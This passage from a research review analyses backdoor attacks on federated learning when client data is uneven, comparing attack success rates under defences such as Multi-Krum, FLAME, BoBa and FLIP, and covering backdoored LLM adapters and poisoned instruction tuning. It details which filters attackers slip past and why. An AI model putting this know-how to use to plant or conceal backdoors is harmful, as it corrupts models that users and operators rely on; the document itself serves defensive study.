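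Lai and colleagues also assess the attack client by client, since an average can hide large differences. Suppose a trigger always works on images from half the classes and works 60% of the time on the rest. On clients with equal numbers of images from every class, the ASR is 80%. If each client holds a single class, the ASR is 100% for half the clients and 60% for the other half, but the average is still 80%. Skew can widen the spread between clients even when they all use the same model.

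How the clients are weighted can also change the average. For instance, if clients with vulnerable classes have fewer images, the average will be higher when every client counts equally than when every image does. A difference as small as 3 points is hard to interpret without the full distribution across clients and several random partitions at each α.

### Repeated attacks and the timing of measurement

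Skew can make little difference to the ASR when an attack is strong or frequent enough to succeed almost every time. Zhang and colleagues compared one-off attacks with attacks in every round, using α = 0.5 and no defence in both cases.

| Dataset | One-off attack | Attack in every round |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.12% | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.72% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.46% | 84.73% |

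On MNIST, the one-off attack's ASR is below 100%, so uneven data could raise or lower it. The repeated attack already reaches 100%, so skew could not raise its ASR further. An experiment with repeated attacks could therefore find no effect even if skew changed how quickly the model learned the backdoor.

Suppose the attack success rate (ASR) starts at zero and each attack closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to 100%. After ten attacks, the ASR is 40% if that share is 5%, and 65% if it is 10%. After 100 attacks, it is over 99% in both cases, so doubling the attacker's influence makes almost no difference by then.

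How often the attacker takes part also depends on how the server selects clients. Some experiments include a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, while others choose clients at random. Fang and Chen tested DBA, which splits the trigger among several clients, with 4 malicious clients out of 20 and α = 1. With random selection, DBA failed on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, even though the server had no defence. F3BA succeeded whether or not malicious clients were guaranteed a place. Guaranteeing attackers a place can therefore make an attack look successful on uneven data when it would fail under random selection.

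The measured ASR also depends on how much time has passed since the last attack. In one run by Wen and colleagues on uneven CIFAR-10 data, the ordinary attack kept an ASR of only about 25% after the attacker had stopped, while the attack that simulates honest training kept about 65%. Measuring ASR right after the last malicious update would miss much of this difference.

A slight change in how quickly the backdoor fades can have a large effect over many rounds. Zhang and colleagues measured the ASR at least 60 rounds after the attack began. If a one-off attack reached 100% and the ASR then fell by a constant proportion each round for 60 rounds, a loss of 0.12% per round would leave 93%, the ASR they measured at α = 2.0. A loss of 0.46% per round would leave 76%, the ASR they measured at α = 0.2. Skew could therefore have lowered the final ASR by making the backdoor fade faster, without making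 it harder to plant. Measuring the ASR after every round would show whether the backdoor was harder to plant or faded faster.

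## Attack success rates when the server filters or limits updates

Defences that compare clients with one another often fail when client data is uneven. In one benchmark, the average attack success rate under Multi-Krum was 5% on IID data and 82% on uneven data. Under norm clipping, which doesn't reject any updates, the average was slightly lower on uneven data than on IID data. The size of the effect depends on the dataset and the attack. If an attack already beats a defence on IID data, uneven data can't raise its success rate much further.

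### Thirteen defences on traffic signs

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences against three attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The attacks were Neurotoxin and two that adapt the trigger during training, A3FL and IBA. The study ran each combination on IID data and on a Dirichlet partition with α = 0.5. Three of the 20 clients (15%) were malicious and attacked from round 30 to round 60.

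This benchmark has no central server. Each client exchanges models with ten neighbours, applies the defence to the models it receives, and averages the result with its own model in equal parts. Every client therefore has its own model and its own ASR, and the benchmark reports the highest ASR among the honest clients. If one of the 17 honest clients had an ASR of 80% and the other 16 had 10%, the benchmark would report 80%, although the average would be 14%.

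Some clients are also more exposed than others. If the attackers are placed at random in the network, about two honest clients will have all three attackers among their ten neighbours. For these clients, 30% of incoming models are malicious, twice the attackers' share of the network.

The table gives each defence's ASR on GTSRB, averaged over the three attacks. The changes are calculated before rounding. The first nine defences evaluate each neighbour's model as a whole, while the last four limit or trim what every neighbour contributes.

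| Defence | What it does with neighbours' models | IID | α = 0.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Keeps those closest to many others | 5% | 82% | +77 |
| MMAD | Scores them on several distance measures | 15% | 81% | +67 |
| DFL-Dual | Clusters them and decides which to trust | 5% | 67% | +62 |
| FLAME | Clusters and clips them, then adds noise | 8% | 37% | +28 |
| UBAR | Filters by distance, then by loss on the client's own data | 5% | 25% | +20 |
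| BALANCE | Accepts those close to the client's own model | 33% | 51% | +18 |
| ABALANCE | Does the same with an adaptive limit | 6% | 18% | +12 |
| DeepSight | Groups those that seem to come from similar data | 45% | 54% | +8 |
| SPP | Filters them by similarity | 13% | 17% | +4 |
| SCCLIP | Limits how far they can pull a client from its own model | 63% | 87% | +24 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values of each parameter | 40% | 39% | −1 |
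| Weak-DP | Clips them and adds noise | 69% | 65% | −4 |
| Norm clipping | Clips them | 58% | 52% | −6 |

The ASR rose for all nine defences that judge whole models. It fell slightly for three of the other four.

### How much of the change comes from detection

Uneven data could also change how readily a model learns the backdoor, which would affect the ASR under every defence. Norm clipping does not try to detect malicious updates, so its 6-point fall in ASR gives an estimate of uneven data's effects other than on detection. Without any loss of detection, Multi-Krum's ASR should also have fallen by about 6 points. It rose by 77, so the loss of detection accounts for about 83 points. The same calculation gives 73 points for MMAD.

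This subtraction assumes that uneven data would otherwise affect both defences equally. That may not be quite true, because norm clipping shrinks long updates more than short ones, and uneven data can change the length of honest updates. But using Weak-DP or the trimmed mean as the baseline gives similar results for Multi-Krum (81 and 78 points).

Using SCCLIP as the baseline would give a lower estimate of 53 points, because its own ASR rose by 24 points. But SCCLIP is less suitable because it also relies on honest clients being alike, even though it rejects no clients. It measures how far each neighbour's model is from the client's own. When clients' data differ, honest neighbours' models are further away, and SCCLIP shrinks their contributions more.

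"Loss of detection" here means both accepting malicious models and rejecting honest ones. A filter that makes enough of these errors can do more harm than no defence.

On the uneven GTSRB data, A3FL seems to have had a higher attack success rate (ASR) under several defenses than under plain averaging. An appendix to *BackDFL* gives an ASR of 58% for plain averaging, apparently in the same setting as the main results, since its figures for FLAME and ABALANCE match them exactly. The ASR was 85% under Multi-Krum, 80% under both MMAD and DFL-Dual, and 77% under DeepSight.

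If three of a client's ten neighbours are malicious, plain averaging gives them 30% of the neighbours' average and 15% of the client's next model, because the client's own model counts for half. If a filter keeps only five neighbours, including all three attackers, these shares double to 60% and 30%. Multi-Krum is prone to keeping attackers and dropping honest neighbours if the malicious models resemble one another and the honest ones are scattered.

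A defense with a low ASR can also reduce honest clients' accuracy. UBAR's ASR averaged 25% on the uneven traffic-sign data, but the worst-off honest client's main-task accuracy fell to 82%, from 93% on IID data. Under the trimmed mean, the worst-off client's accuracy stayed at 94%.

### An attack that beats every defence on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, IBA defeated all 13 defences even when the data was IID, with attack success rates from 68% under DeepSight to 95% under SPP. On non-IID data, the rates ranged from 77% to 94%, and the average across the defences rose only from 79% to 84%. Under Multi-Krum, the rate rose from 78% to 79% on CIFAR-10, but from 5% to 84% on traffic signs.

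Bouchiha and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 classes are easier to confuse, which gives an optimised trigger an advantage under any defence. The experiments on the two datasets also used different networks, so the images may not be the only reason. In either case, the IBA results on CIFAR-10 provide little evidence about whether uneven data hides malicious clients, because the defences were already failing to stop them.

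A3FL's ASR had more room to change. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 37% to 78% under Multi-Krum and from 18% to 63% under MMAD. It also rose from 24% to 39% under norm clipping, so uneven data seems to have helped this attack even without a filter. Subtracting that rise leaves about 25 points for Multi-Krum and 29 for MMAD, much less than on GTSRB.

Averaged over all three attacks, the attack success rate under norm clipping rose by 7 points on CIFAR-10 but fell by 6 points on GTSRB. The same partitioning method and attacks can have opposite effects on two datasets when no defence assesses the clients, so an experiment needs a baseline on its own dataset.

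### Conflicting figures for the same attack

The appendix to *BackDFL* also varies α from 0.3 to 1.0 on GTSRB, using A3FL and 15% malicious clients. These results conflict with the paper's main results.

| Defence | Main results, α = 0.5 | Appendix, α from 0.3 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MMAD | 80% | 3% to 6% |
| FLAME | 36% | 3% to 6% |
| ABALANCE | 7% | At most 5% |
| UBAR | 26% | 36% to 46% |
| SPP | 5% | 36% to 46% |

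A shorter attack could explain the low figures for MMAD and FLAME. In the main results, the attack ran from round 30 to round 60. The appendix gives no attack window for its α experiment, but the experiment shown beside it, which tests another setting, used a window of only six rounds. If the α experiment did too, the attackers had much less time to plant the backdoor.

But a shorter attack should also have lowered the ASR under UBAR and SPP, and the appendix reports higher ASRs for both. Some other setting must have differed, or results must vary a lot between runs. The setting may have been the length of local training. FLAME's ASR against A3FL was 10% when clients trained for one epoch (one pass through their data) per round, 36% with five epochs and 48% with ten. A difference in local training could explain FLAME's low ASR, but not SPP's high one.

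Some of the other results are also erratic. ABALANCE had an ASR of 58% with batches of 16 images, 7% with 32, 23% with 48 and 10% with 64. There is no obvious reason for the rate to fall, rise and fall again, so chance may play a large part. The main results give one figure per setting, without the spread between runs, so a difference of 10 or 20 points for a single defence may not mean much.

Multi-Krum's increase is harder to attribute to chance, because its ASR rose from 5–6% to 77–85% for all three attacks. However, if all three were tested on the same partition, any peculiarities of that partition would affect all three results.

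The appendix and the main results also conflict on norm clipping. According to the appendix, the defence deteriorates markedly when data is highly uneven, but in the main results the ASR under norm clipping on GTSRB fell for every attack. Both could be true if the ASR falls between IID data and α = 0.5 and then rises again towards α = 0.3. If the main results are wrong about norm clipping, the estimate of 83 points for Multi-Krum is too high by the amount they understate the change in ASR under norm clipping.

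### Similar failures with a central server

A defence is at a disadvantage without a central server. In a test by Bouchiha and colleagues on smartphone motion data, Multi-Krum, FLAME and SPP kept Neurotoxin's attack success rate (ASR) to about 16% to 21% when a central server applied them. When each client instead applied SPP to its neighbours' models, Neurotoxin's ASR was close to 100%. Each client receives only a few models, and as its own model absorbs the backdoor, malicious models differ less from it.

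However, filters can fail just as badly with a server. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a server and 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and selected ten clients per round. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10 as the average ASR over the last 20 rounds. BadNets uses a fixed trigger, and LP concentrates the backdoor in a few layers of the network. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server trains on a small clean dataset.

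| Server rule | BadNets, IID | BadNets, uneven | LP, IID | LP, uneven | A3FL, IID | A3FL, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99% | 98% | 96% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 5% | 1% | 51% | 94% | 6% | 10% |
| Multi-Krum | 4% | 56% | 97% | 21% | 5% | 100% |
| FLAME | 3% | 93% | 90% | 96% | 4% | 100% |
| FLTrust | 65% | 89% | 94% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| FLIP | 10% | 4% | 7% | 9% | 100% | 100% |

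A3FL's attack success rate against Multi-Krum and FLAME rose from nearly 0% on IID data to 100% on uneven data. Under FedAvg, which has no defence, it was 100% on both, so the FedAvg results can't show whether uneven data made the backdoor easier to learn. But because the backdoor was already fully effective on IID data without a defence, the rise under Multi-Krum and FLAME must come mainly from their filtering working less well on uneven data.

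Yan and colleagues probably used data that was only slightly uneven across clients. They set a parameter h to 0.9 on a scale where 1 means IID, so h isn't an ordinary Dirichlet α. Under BadNets, FedAvg's main-task accuracy was 87.3% on the IID data and 85.8% on the uneven data, a much smaller change than the one in the attack success rate against the filters.

LP had the opposite result under Multi-Krum and FLTrust. It had already beaten both defences on IID data, so uneven data could do little to weaken their detection, and may have made LP's updates less likely to pass. Multi-Krum was still unreliable on uneven data, where the ASR averaged 21% but reached 87% in at least one of the last 20 rounds.

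FLAME's failure did not recur on CIFAR-100. A3FL's ASR under FLAME was about 1% on both identically and non-identically distributed data, while under Multi-Krum it rose from 1% to 100%. A result for one filter on one dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict how another filter will perform, even if both compare clients.

An attack can also succeed so often against a filter that the degree of skew makes almost no difference. In *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026), the ASR under Krum was 99.94% at α = 0.7, 98.02% at α = 0.5 and 98.20% at α = 0.3.

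### When a low success rate means a broken model

Judged by ASR alone, Krum seems to be the best defence against BadNets on the uneven data in Yan and colleagues' experiment, with an ASR of 1%, but its main-task accuracy was only 44%, down from 77% on IID data. Krum keeps one client's update each round, and when clients' data differ, one client's data represents the rest poorly. The ASR may be low simply because the model learned too little to pick up the backdoor.

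In *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025) also warn that a low ASR can be misleading. They tested several defences on Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, with 60% of the clients malicious. ASR was high against many defences under strong skew, but at α = 0.1 it was low against some because training had collapsed. Judged by ASR alone, these defences would appear to recover as the data became more uneven.

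A collapsed model can also have a high ASR without any backdoor. If it assigns every image to one class and that class is the target, the ASR is 100%. Comparing the model's predictions on the same images with and without the trigger would reveal this.

### Making honest updates more alike

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* tests more directly whether differences among honest updates cause filters to fail. In its proposed defence, FedDAB, the server checks each update's overall direction and the signs of its largest values. Honest clients also train with an extra term that keeps their models' internal features close to the global model's, which makes their updates more alike in length and direction.

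The table shows results for the different parts of FedDAB on CIFAR-100 with 30% malicious clients. Each figure is an average over four attacks, and the versions with two checks used the signs of all values instead of only the largest ones.

| Version | α = 1.0 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction check | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Direction check and extra training term | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| Both checks | 1.8% | 6.5% |
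| Both checks and extra training term | 0.9% | 2.2% |

With the direction check alone, the attack success rate (ASR) was 25 points higher at α = 0.5 than at α = 1.0. Adding the extra training term lowered the ASR at α = 0.5 by 11.5 points, with no change to the server's check. This drop is expected if the check fails because honest updates point in too many directions.

The extra term might also make the backdoor harder to learn, which would lower the ASR without improving detection. A run with the extra term and no checks would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. At α = 1.0 the ASR was already too low to show much of an effect either way.

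Adding the second check helped more than the extra training, reducing the ASR at α = 0.5 from 27.9% to 6.5%, presumably because an update whose overall direction looks ordinary may still have unusual signs. The complete FedDAB, which also uses information from earlier rounds, kept the ASR below 6% at α = 0.1 on both CIFAR datasets with up to 40% malicious clients.

FedDAB requires honest clients to run extra computations during training. The server also has to store the signs of each client's recent updates. In most of the experiments, 20 clients took part in every round, so this history was always up to date, but in a network of millions of phones, a client might take part only once.

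### Comparing clients that have similar data

BoBa, the defence by Wang and colleagues, allows for uneven data by comparing clients that have classes in common. The server estimates each client's classes from its update, forms one group per class, and puts each client in several groups. Within each group, it counts how often each client is among the others' nearest neighbours. Clients that are counted more often get more weight in the average.

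On CIFAR-10, the average ASR over four attacks was 61% with plain averaging, 82% with Krum and less than 1% with BoBa, so Krum was again worse than no defence. BoBa also kept the ASR low when Wang and colleagues varied how uneven the data was.

The data used to test BoBa was never very uneven. Even at the most extreme setting, where all the images are in shards, the average client has about 7 effective classes out of 10 if the shards are assigned at random, compared with 4 in a symmetric Dirichlet partition at α = 0.5. BoBa needs several honest clients in every group, and under stronger skew there may not be enough. For example, if only one honest client had pictures of cacti, there would be no suitable client to compare it with.

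BoBa also reduces privacy somewhat, because the server learns roughly which classes each client has. In a hospital network, that could reveal which diseases a hospital treats. The server must also compare every pair of clients, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, from 1,225 for 50 clients to 499,500 for 1,000. Wang and colleagues suggest splitting large populations into random subgroups to reduce this. They found that BoBa worked well when fewer than 30% of clients were malicious.

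Bouchiha and colleagues propose ABALANCE, which adapts to uneven data without estimating which classes each client has. A client accepts a neighbour's model if it is close enough to its own. The distance limit depends on how far away the neighbours' models typically are and how much those distances vary, so it is looser for more varied neighbours early in training and tightens later. On GTSRB with uneven data, the average ASR was 18%, compared with 51% under BALANCE's original limit. ABALANCE didn't help against IBA on CIFAR-10, where the ASR was 91%.

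### Mixing updates before filtering them

A server can also mix updates before applying a robust rule, either by bucketing (Karimireddy and colleagues) or by averaging each update with its nearest neighbours (Allouah and colleagues). Mixing makes the rule less likely to discard an honest client only because its data is unusual, but malicious updates contaminate any average that includes them.

If one of ten updates is malicious and the server averages them in pairs, one of the five pairs is contaminated, so the malicious share of the inputs rises from 10% to 20%. If three of the ten are malicious, an average of 2.7 pairs contain at least one malicious update. Most of the robust rule's inputs would then usually be contaminated, although 70% of the original updates were benign.

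Each contaminated pair is weaker than the original malicious update, which may offset some of this. Karimireddy and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues tested whether attackers could disrupt training, so their experiments don't show whether mixing lowers a backdoor's ASR.

### Training honest clients to resist triggers

In FLIP, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, honest clients counter the backdoor themselves, so the server doesn't need to judge clients. Each honest client searches for small patterns that make the current global model misclassify its images. It adds these patterns to some of its training images and trains on them with the correct labels. This training tends to lower the model's confidence on triggered images, so FLIP also rejects the finished model's predictions when their confidence is too low.

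Since FLIP doesn't compare clients, differences among honest updates shouldn't affect it much. Yan and colleagues' results support this. With FLIP in place, the ASR of BadNets fell from 10% to 4% when data became uneven, and the ASR of LP rose from 7% to 9%. A3FL's ASR was 100% on both kinds of data, so FLIP failed against it for some reason other than uneven data, perhaps because A3FL keeps adapting its trigger to the model.

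Label skew can still weaken FLIP, because a client can't train on images of a class it doesn't have. Ideally, a client searches each pair of classes in both directions, for patterns that make the model classify images of the first class as the second and for patterns that do the reverse. A client with enough images of only one of the two classes can search in only one direction. If few honest clients hold a class, images of that class may have little protection.

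The training also requires a lot of computation from clients. Zhang and colleagues reduce this by concentrating on the most promising pairs of classes and reusing results from earlier rounds. FedBAP, a similar defence by Yan and colleagues, kept the average ASR below 3% against all three attacks on CIFAR-10, but with their settings, each client passes through its data 12 times per round instead of twice. Before the defence starts, each client also needs about 1,000 passes to search for trigger shapes across the ten classes and another 100 to find a suitable pattern. This may be feasible for a hospital's servers but is demanding for a phone.

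### Using shared data to repair the model

Another approach is to give the server some data of its own. In Alharbi and colleagues' method, the server clusters clients' models by how similar they are to the current global model and keeps the most similar cluster. It selects the models closest to the middle of that cluster. It then averages their predictions on unlabelled images and trains the new global model to reproduce the averages. Without this last step, accuracy was about 20% lower.

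In these experiments the server had unlabelled data equal to 16% of the total training data, which may be hard to find when the clients' data is private. The first step also relies on honest models being more similar to the global model than malicious ones. But Zawad and colleagues found that models from honest clients with skewed data are sometimes less similar.

If the server wrongly flags an honest client, it also withholds the next global model, so the client keeps training its old one. This could move the client even further from the global model and lead the server to flag it again in the next round. A variant of the method sends flagged clients a slightly altered global model, which should reduce this problem.

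A simpler use of the shared data is to retrain the model directly. Zawad and colleagues reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 76% to 26% by retraining on a small shared dataset. This doesn't require identifying the malicious clients, but someone has to collect a dataset that represents all the clients.

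## Experiments on data divided by its real users

Most of the experiments so far divide images at random among simulated clients. In a natural partition, each client holds the data of one real person, so clients also differ in handwriting, vocabulary and how much they write. Backdoors work on such data too, but it is harder to tell whether the natural partition makes them work better, since experiments that use one usually change the dataset and the model as well.

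### What real users' data looks like

*LEAF* (Caldas, Duddu and colleagues, 2018) collects several datasets that record who produced each example. In FEMNIST, each client is one writer, and the 62 classes are the ten digits and the lowercase and uppercase letters. In Sentiment140 (Sent140), each client is a Twitter user, and the labels come from the emoticons in the tweets. In the Reddit dataset, each client is a user who commented in December 2017, and the usual task is to predict the next word.

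| Dataset | Clients | Mean examples per client | Standard deviation | Standard deviation / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 3,550 | 227 | 89 | 0.39 |
| Sentiment140 | 660,120 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 1.95 |
| Reddit | 1,660,820 | 34 | 63 | 1.85 |

The last column shows how much client sizes vary. With ten classes and many clients, the per-class Dirichlet procedure gives a value of 0.45 at α = 0.5, slightly more than FEMNIST. To match Reddit, α would have to be about 0.03, which would leave clients with about 1.3 effective classes. The procedure can't produce size differences as large as Reddit's without extreme label skew.

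In natural partitions, clients' data differs in several ways at once. Two FEMNIST writers can have the same number of sevens and still have different data, because one crosses the stem and the other doesn't. Sentiment140 users with a single tweet have only one of the two classes, so their small datasets create label skew. In next-word prediction, the next word is the label, so someone who writes mostly about football has unusual inputs and unusual labels.

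Researchers often remove some of this variety. For their Reddit experiments, Dao and colleagues used a different collection of comments and dropped authors with fewer than 100 posts. Hsu and colleagues considered FEMNIST and similar datasets too small and unrepresentative of what people have on their devices. Their own photo datasets, divided by photographer, would suit backdoor experiments, but Hsu and colleagues didn't test any attacks.

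### Detectors on photographs and handwriting

Dao and colleagues ran the same attacks on CIFAR-10, divided among 100 clients with α = 0.5, and on FEMNIST, divided by writer. In both cases the attacker controlled 10% of the clients and started after the model had converged. Malicious clients attacked whenever the server selected them.

The table shows how four detectors performed against a fixed trigger. Precision is the share of flagged updates that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates that the detector flagged.

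| Detector | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Precision, FEMNIST | Recall, CIFAR-10 | Recall, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 26.3% | 83.0% | 26.3% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 58.1% | 10.4% | 93.7% |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 69.4% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 10.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% |

These figures cover only rounds with at least one malicious client. Malicious updates make up about 15% of the total in those rounds on CIFAR-10 and 10% on FEMNIST, so a detector that flagged updates at random would have the same precision. Multi-Krum's precision was more than five times the random level on CIFAR-10 and two and a half times on FEMNIST. DeepSight and FLAME did worse than chance on CIFAR-10 but better than chance on FEMNIST.

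Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. It rejected exactly that many, so its precision and recall are equal. Even so, its precision on FEMNIST was 2.1% against an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger, and 0.2% against IBA. Both are far below chance, so the malicious updates must usually have been closer to the other updates than some honest ones were.

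Multi-Krum's results fit the idea that differences between real users make malicious updates harder to detect, but DeepSight's results do not, because DeepSight detected far more malicious updates on the naturally divided data.

The number of clients per round may explain part of DeepSight's improvement. The server selected 10 clients per round on CIFAR-10 and 30 on FEMNIST. With 10% malicious clients, about 61% of attacked rounds on CIFAR-10 have just one malicious update, compared with 15% on FEMNIST. DeepSight groups similar updates, and a lone malicious update has no other malicious update to be grouped with.

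The two experiments also used different networks, a ResNet-18 for the colour photographs and the much smaller LeNet for the greyscale characters, and the number of classes rose from 10 to 62. Because so much changed at once, the comparison can't isolate the partition's effect on either detector.

### Attack success rates on the same two datasets

The attack success rates don't consistently rise or fall either. The table gives their averages over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack. "Rare input" is the attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger.

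| Server rule | Fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 | Fixed trigger, FEMNIST | Rare input, CIFAR-10 | Rare input, FEMNIST | A3FL, CIFAR-10 | A3FL, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58% | 65% | 47% | 92% | 97% | 60% |
| Norm clipping | 49% | 67% | 47% | 94% | 90% | 65% |
| Median | 60% | 26% | 51% | 89% | 99% | 54% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 86% | 57% | 93% | 100% | 86% |
| Krum | 5% | 0.2% | 33% | 97% | 32% | 3% |

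Under FedAvg, the ASR was higher on FEMNIST for two attacks and lower for A3FL, DBA and IBA. For DBA it fell from 38% to 0.2%, while for IBA it fell slightly and stayed close to 100%. Dao and colleagues attribute the weaker results of A3FL and IBA to FEMNIST's small greyscale images, which leave less room to optimise a trigger. Their explanation does not involve how the data are divided.

Krum almost completely stopped the fixed trigger on FEMNIST, even though Multi-Krum found only a quarter of the malicious updates. These results are compatible because Krum keeps only the most central update, while Multi-Krum in this version discards the few least central ones. Multi-Krum would therefore miss malicious updates in the middle of the ranking, but Krum would not select them either.

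The fixed-trigger backdoor also faded sooner on FEMNIST. Under FedAvg on CIFAR-10, its ASR stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack ended, compared with only 48 rounds on FEMNIST. The rare-input backdoor lasted longer on FEMNIST, at 198 rounds, while its ASR on CIFAR-10 barely reached 50%.

### Comparing partitions of the same data

A controlled test would run the same attack on the same dataset and model and change only the partition. No published study seems to have done this with both a natural and a Dirichlet partition.

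FEMNIST would suit such a test. One run could use the real writers. A second could swap images between writers while keeping each client's number of examples in every class, which would remove differences in handwriting but preserve label skew and client size. A third could shuffle all the images among clients while keeping each client's size the same. Comparing the first two runs would isolate the effect of handwriting, provided the malicious clients' data stayed the same.

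Caldas and colleagues made a simpler comparison, without an attacker. Their model for predicting the next word in Reddit comments reached 13.35% accuracy with the comments divided by user and 12.60% with all users' comments mixed together. Dividing data by user therefore doesn't necessarily make the main task harder.

Some researchers replace FEMNIST's natural partition by writer with one made by Dirichlet sampling, so a study that uses the dataset may not test a natural partition. Lai and colleagues did this, varying α from 100 to 0.01. If a researcher pools all the characters before dividing them, a client with 227 characters gets the handwriting of about 220 people, and the differences in style between clients almost disappear.

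Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, kept more of the structure. They split each writer's characters among as many as ten clients by Dirichlet sampling with α = 1, producing 34,000 clients with about 20 images each. Each client still has one person's handwriting, but up to nine other clients have handwriting from the same person, so some clients are more alike than different people would be.

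### Tweets and Reddit comments

Dao and colleagues also attacked two language tasks on natural partitions, again with 10% malicious clients. On Sentiment140, a trigger sentence at the start of a tweet made the model classify it as positive. On Reddit, when given the first words of a chosen sentence, the model completed it with the attacker's word. Both ASRs stayed above 95% during the 200 rounds of the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards.

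These experiments tested only model replacement, in which malicious clients enlarge their updates enough to overwrite the shared model. This attack is so strong that uneven data can make little difference. The results show that text divided by its real users is vulnerable, but they don't show that the division makes it more vulnerable, because there was no comparison run on shuffled tweets or comments.

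### Fine-tuning large language models

In several recent experiments, clients fine-tune a pretrained large language model. To save memory and bandwidth, they usually leave the original model unchanged and train only a small add-on called an adapter.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied α while fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. The backdoor made the model give negative answers to prompts containing a trigger. The table shows the ASR of five attacks under FedAvg.

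| Attack | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 10 | α = 100 | IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 64% | 72% | 75% | 74% | 76% |
| CTBA | 86% | 84% | 85% | 88% | 82% |
| MTBA | 6% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Sleeper | 41% | 39% | 42% | 55% | 42% |
| VPI | 82% | 85% | 80% | 91% | 81% |
| Average | 56% | 62% | 68% | 73% | 66% |

Chen and colleagues write that uneven data substantially amplifies backdoor attacks, but their own figures show the opposite. The average ASR was 10 points lower at α = 0.1 than on IID data. (Their text also gives the α = 0.5 average as the result for α = 0.1.)

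Uneven data seems to have weakened one attack, MTBA, considerably and made little difference to the other four. MTBA, which uses several triggers, accounts for about 85% of the fall in the average. Without it, the average is 68% at α = 0.1 and 70% on IID data. The partition at α = 100 is nearly IID, yet its average is 7 points above the IID result, so differences of that size may be chance.

Detection got somewhat harder as α fell. Chen and colleagues' own defence, FedGraph, links clients whose updates point in similar directions, then looks for clients with an unusual position in the resulting network. It caught 98% of malicious updates at α = 10 and 85% at α = 0.1, while the share of honest updates it rejected rose from 1% to 5%. Most of the decline came from Sleeper, where it caught only 56% at α = 0.1. Even so, the average ASR under FedGraph stayed below 3% at every α.

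*BadPromptFL* (2025) tested a related method, in which clients tune the prompts of models that handle both images and text. The ASR stayed high on four datasets at every α from 0.1 to 0.9.

Defences can also test what an adapter does instead of comparing its parameters with those of other clients. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) evaluates this approach in a network of 16 participants with non-IID data and no server. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger word. With no defence, the ASR among the attacker's neighbours averaged 48% to 63%.

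In the CHORUS defence, participants prompt each adapter they receive, check how readily it copies a refusal from an example, and share the results with the adapter's other recipients. CHORUS detected every backdoored adapter and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. AlignIns, which compares the updates themselves, rejected over a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. Uneven data should interfere less with a test like CHORUS's, because an honest participant with unusual data may send an unusual adapter but has no reason to send one that copies refusals.

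A backdoor can also enter a model without any malicious client. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) scattered poisoned examples among ten honest clients, as might happen if people unknowingly download contaminated data. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the ASR was above 90%. Krum kept it close to zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed when most did. Their main experiments used IID data, so a poisoned update can look normal even among similar clients if most of them have the same poison.

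### Conditions in deployed systems

An attacker share of 10% is very high for a service with many users. In Dao and colleagues' Reddit experiment, it means controlling the accounts or devices of about 8,300 of the 83,293 people. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that a realistic attacker could poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients in a large phone network, or fully control 0.01%. Breaking into devices and keeping control of them is expensive, and an attacker who could do this on a large scale could make money more easily through fraud.

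The share of malicious clients affects how often an attack can happen. If the server selects 100 clients per round and 10% of all clients are malicious, it picks at least one malicious client in practically every round. At 0.1% this happens in about one round in ten, and at 0.01% in about one in a hundred. Sun and colleagues tested backdoors on digits from 3,383 real writers and found that success depended largely on the share of attackers, declining when that share fell below 1%.

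Rare attackers can still succeed by sending greatly enlarged updates, but norm clipping is effective against such updates. When Dao and colleagues limited this kind of attack to a single round, its attack success rate (ASR) on handwriting data was 88% under FedAvg and 0.5% under norm clipping.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoning did little damage under realistic conditions, but they studied only attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, not backdoors. They note that changing labels can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences but has no effect as an attack on accuracy. They also had to simulate their clients, because the data from real deployments is proprietary.

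According to the same paper, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in practice in 2021. Experiments in which the server only averages are the most relevant to systems that still work this way.

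## Why success rates from different papers are hard to compare

Besides dividing the data differently, published experiments differ in how often attackers take part, what data the attackers hold, and how researchers calculate the attack success rate (ASR). Even within one paper, changing α changes several other things, any of which could raise or lower the ASR.

### Different experiments at the same α

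Before building their benchmark, Dao and colleagues reviewed the settings of earlier papers. They found α values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and both the weighted and unweighted versions of FedAvg. In some papers, the attacker took part in a single round with an enlarged update. In others, it took part once every few rounds. In still others, all attackers took part in every round of an attack window.

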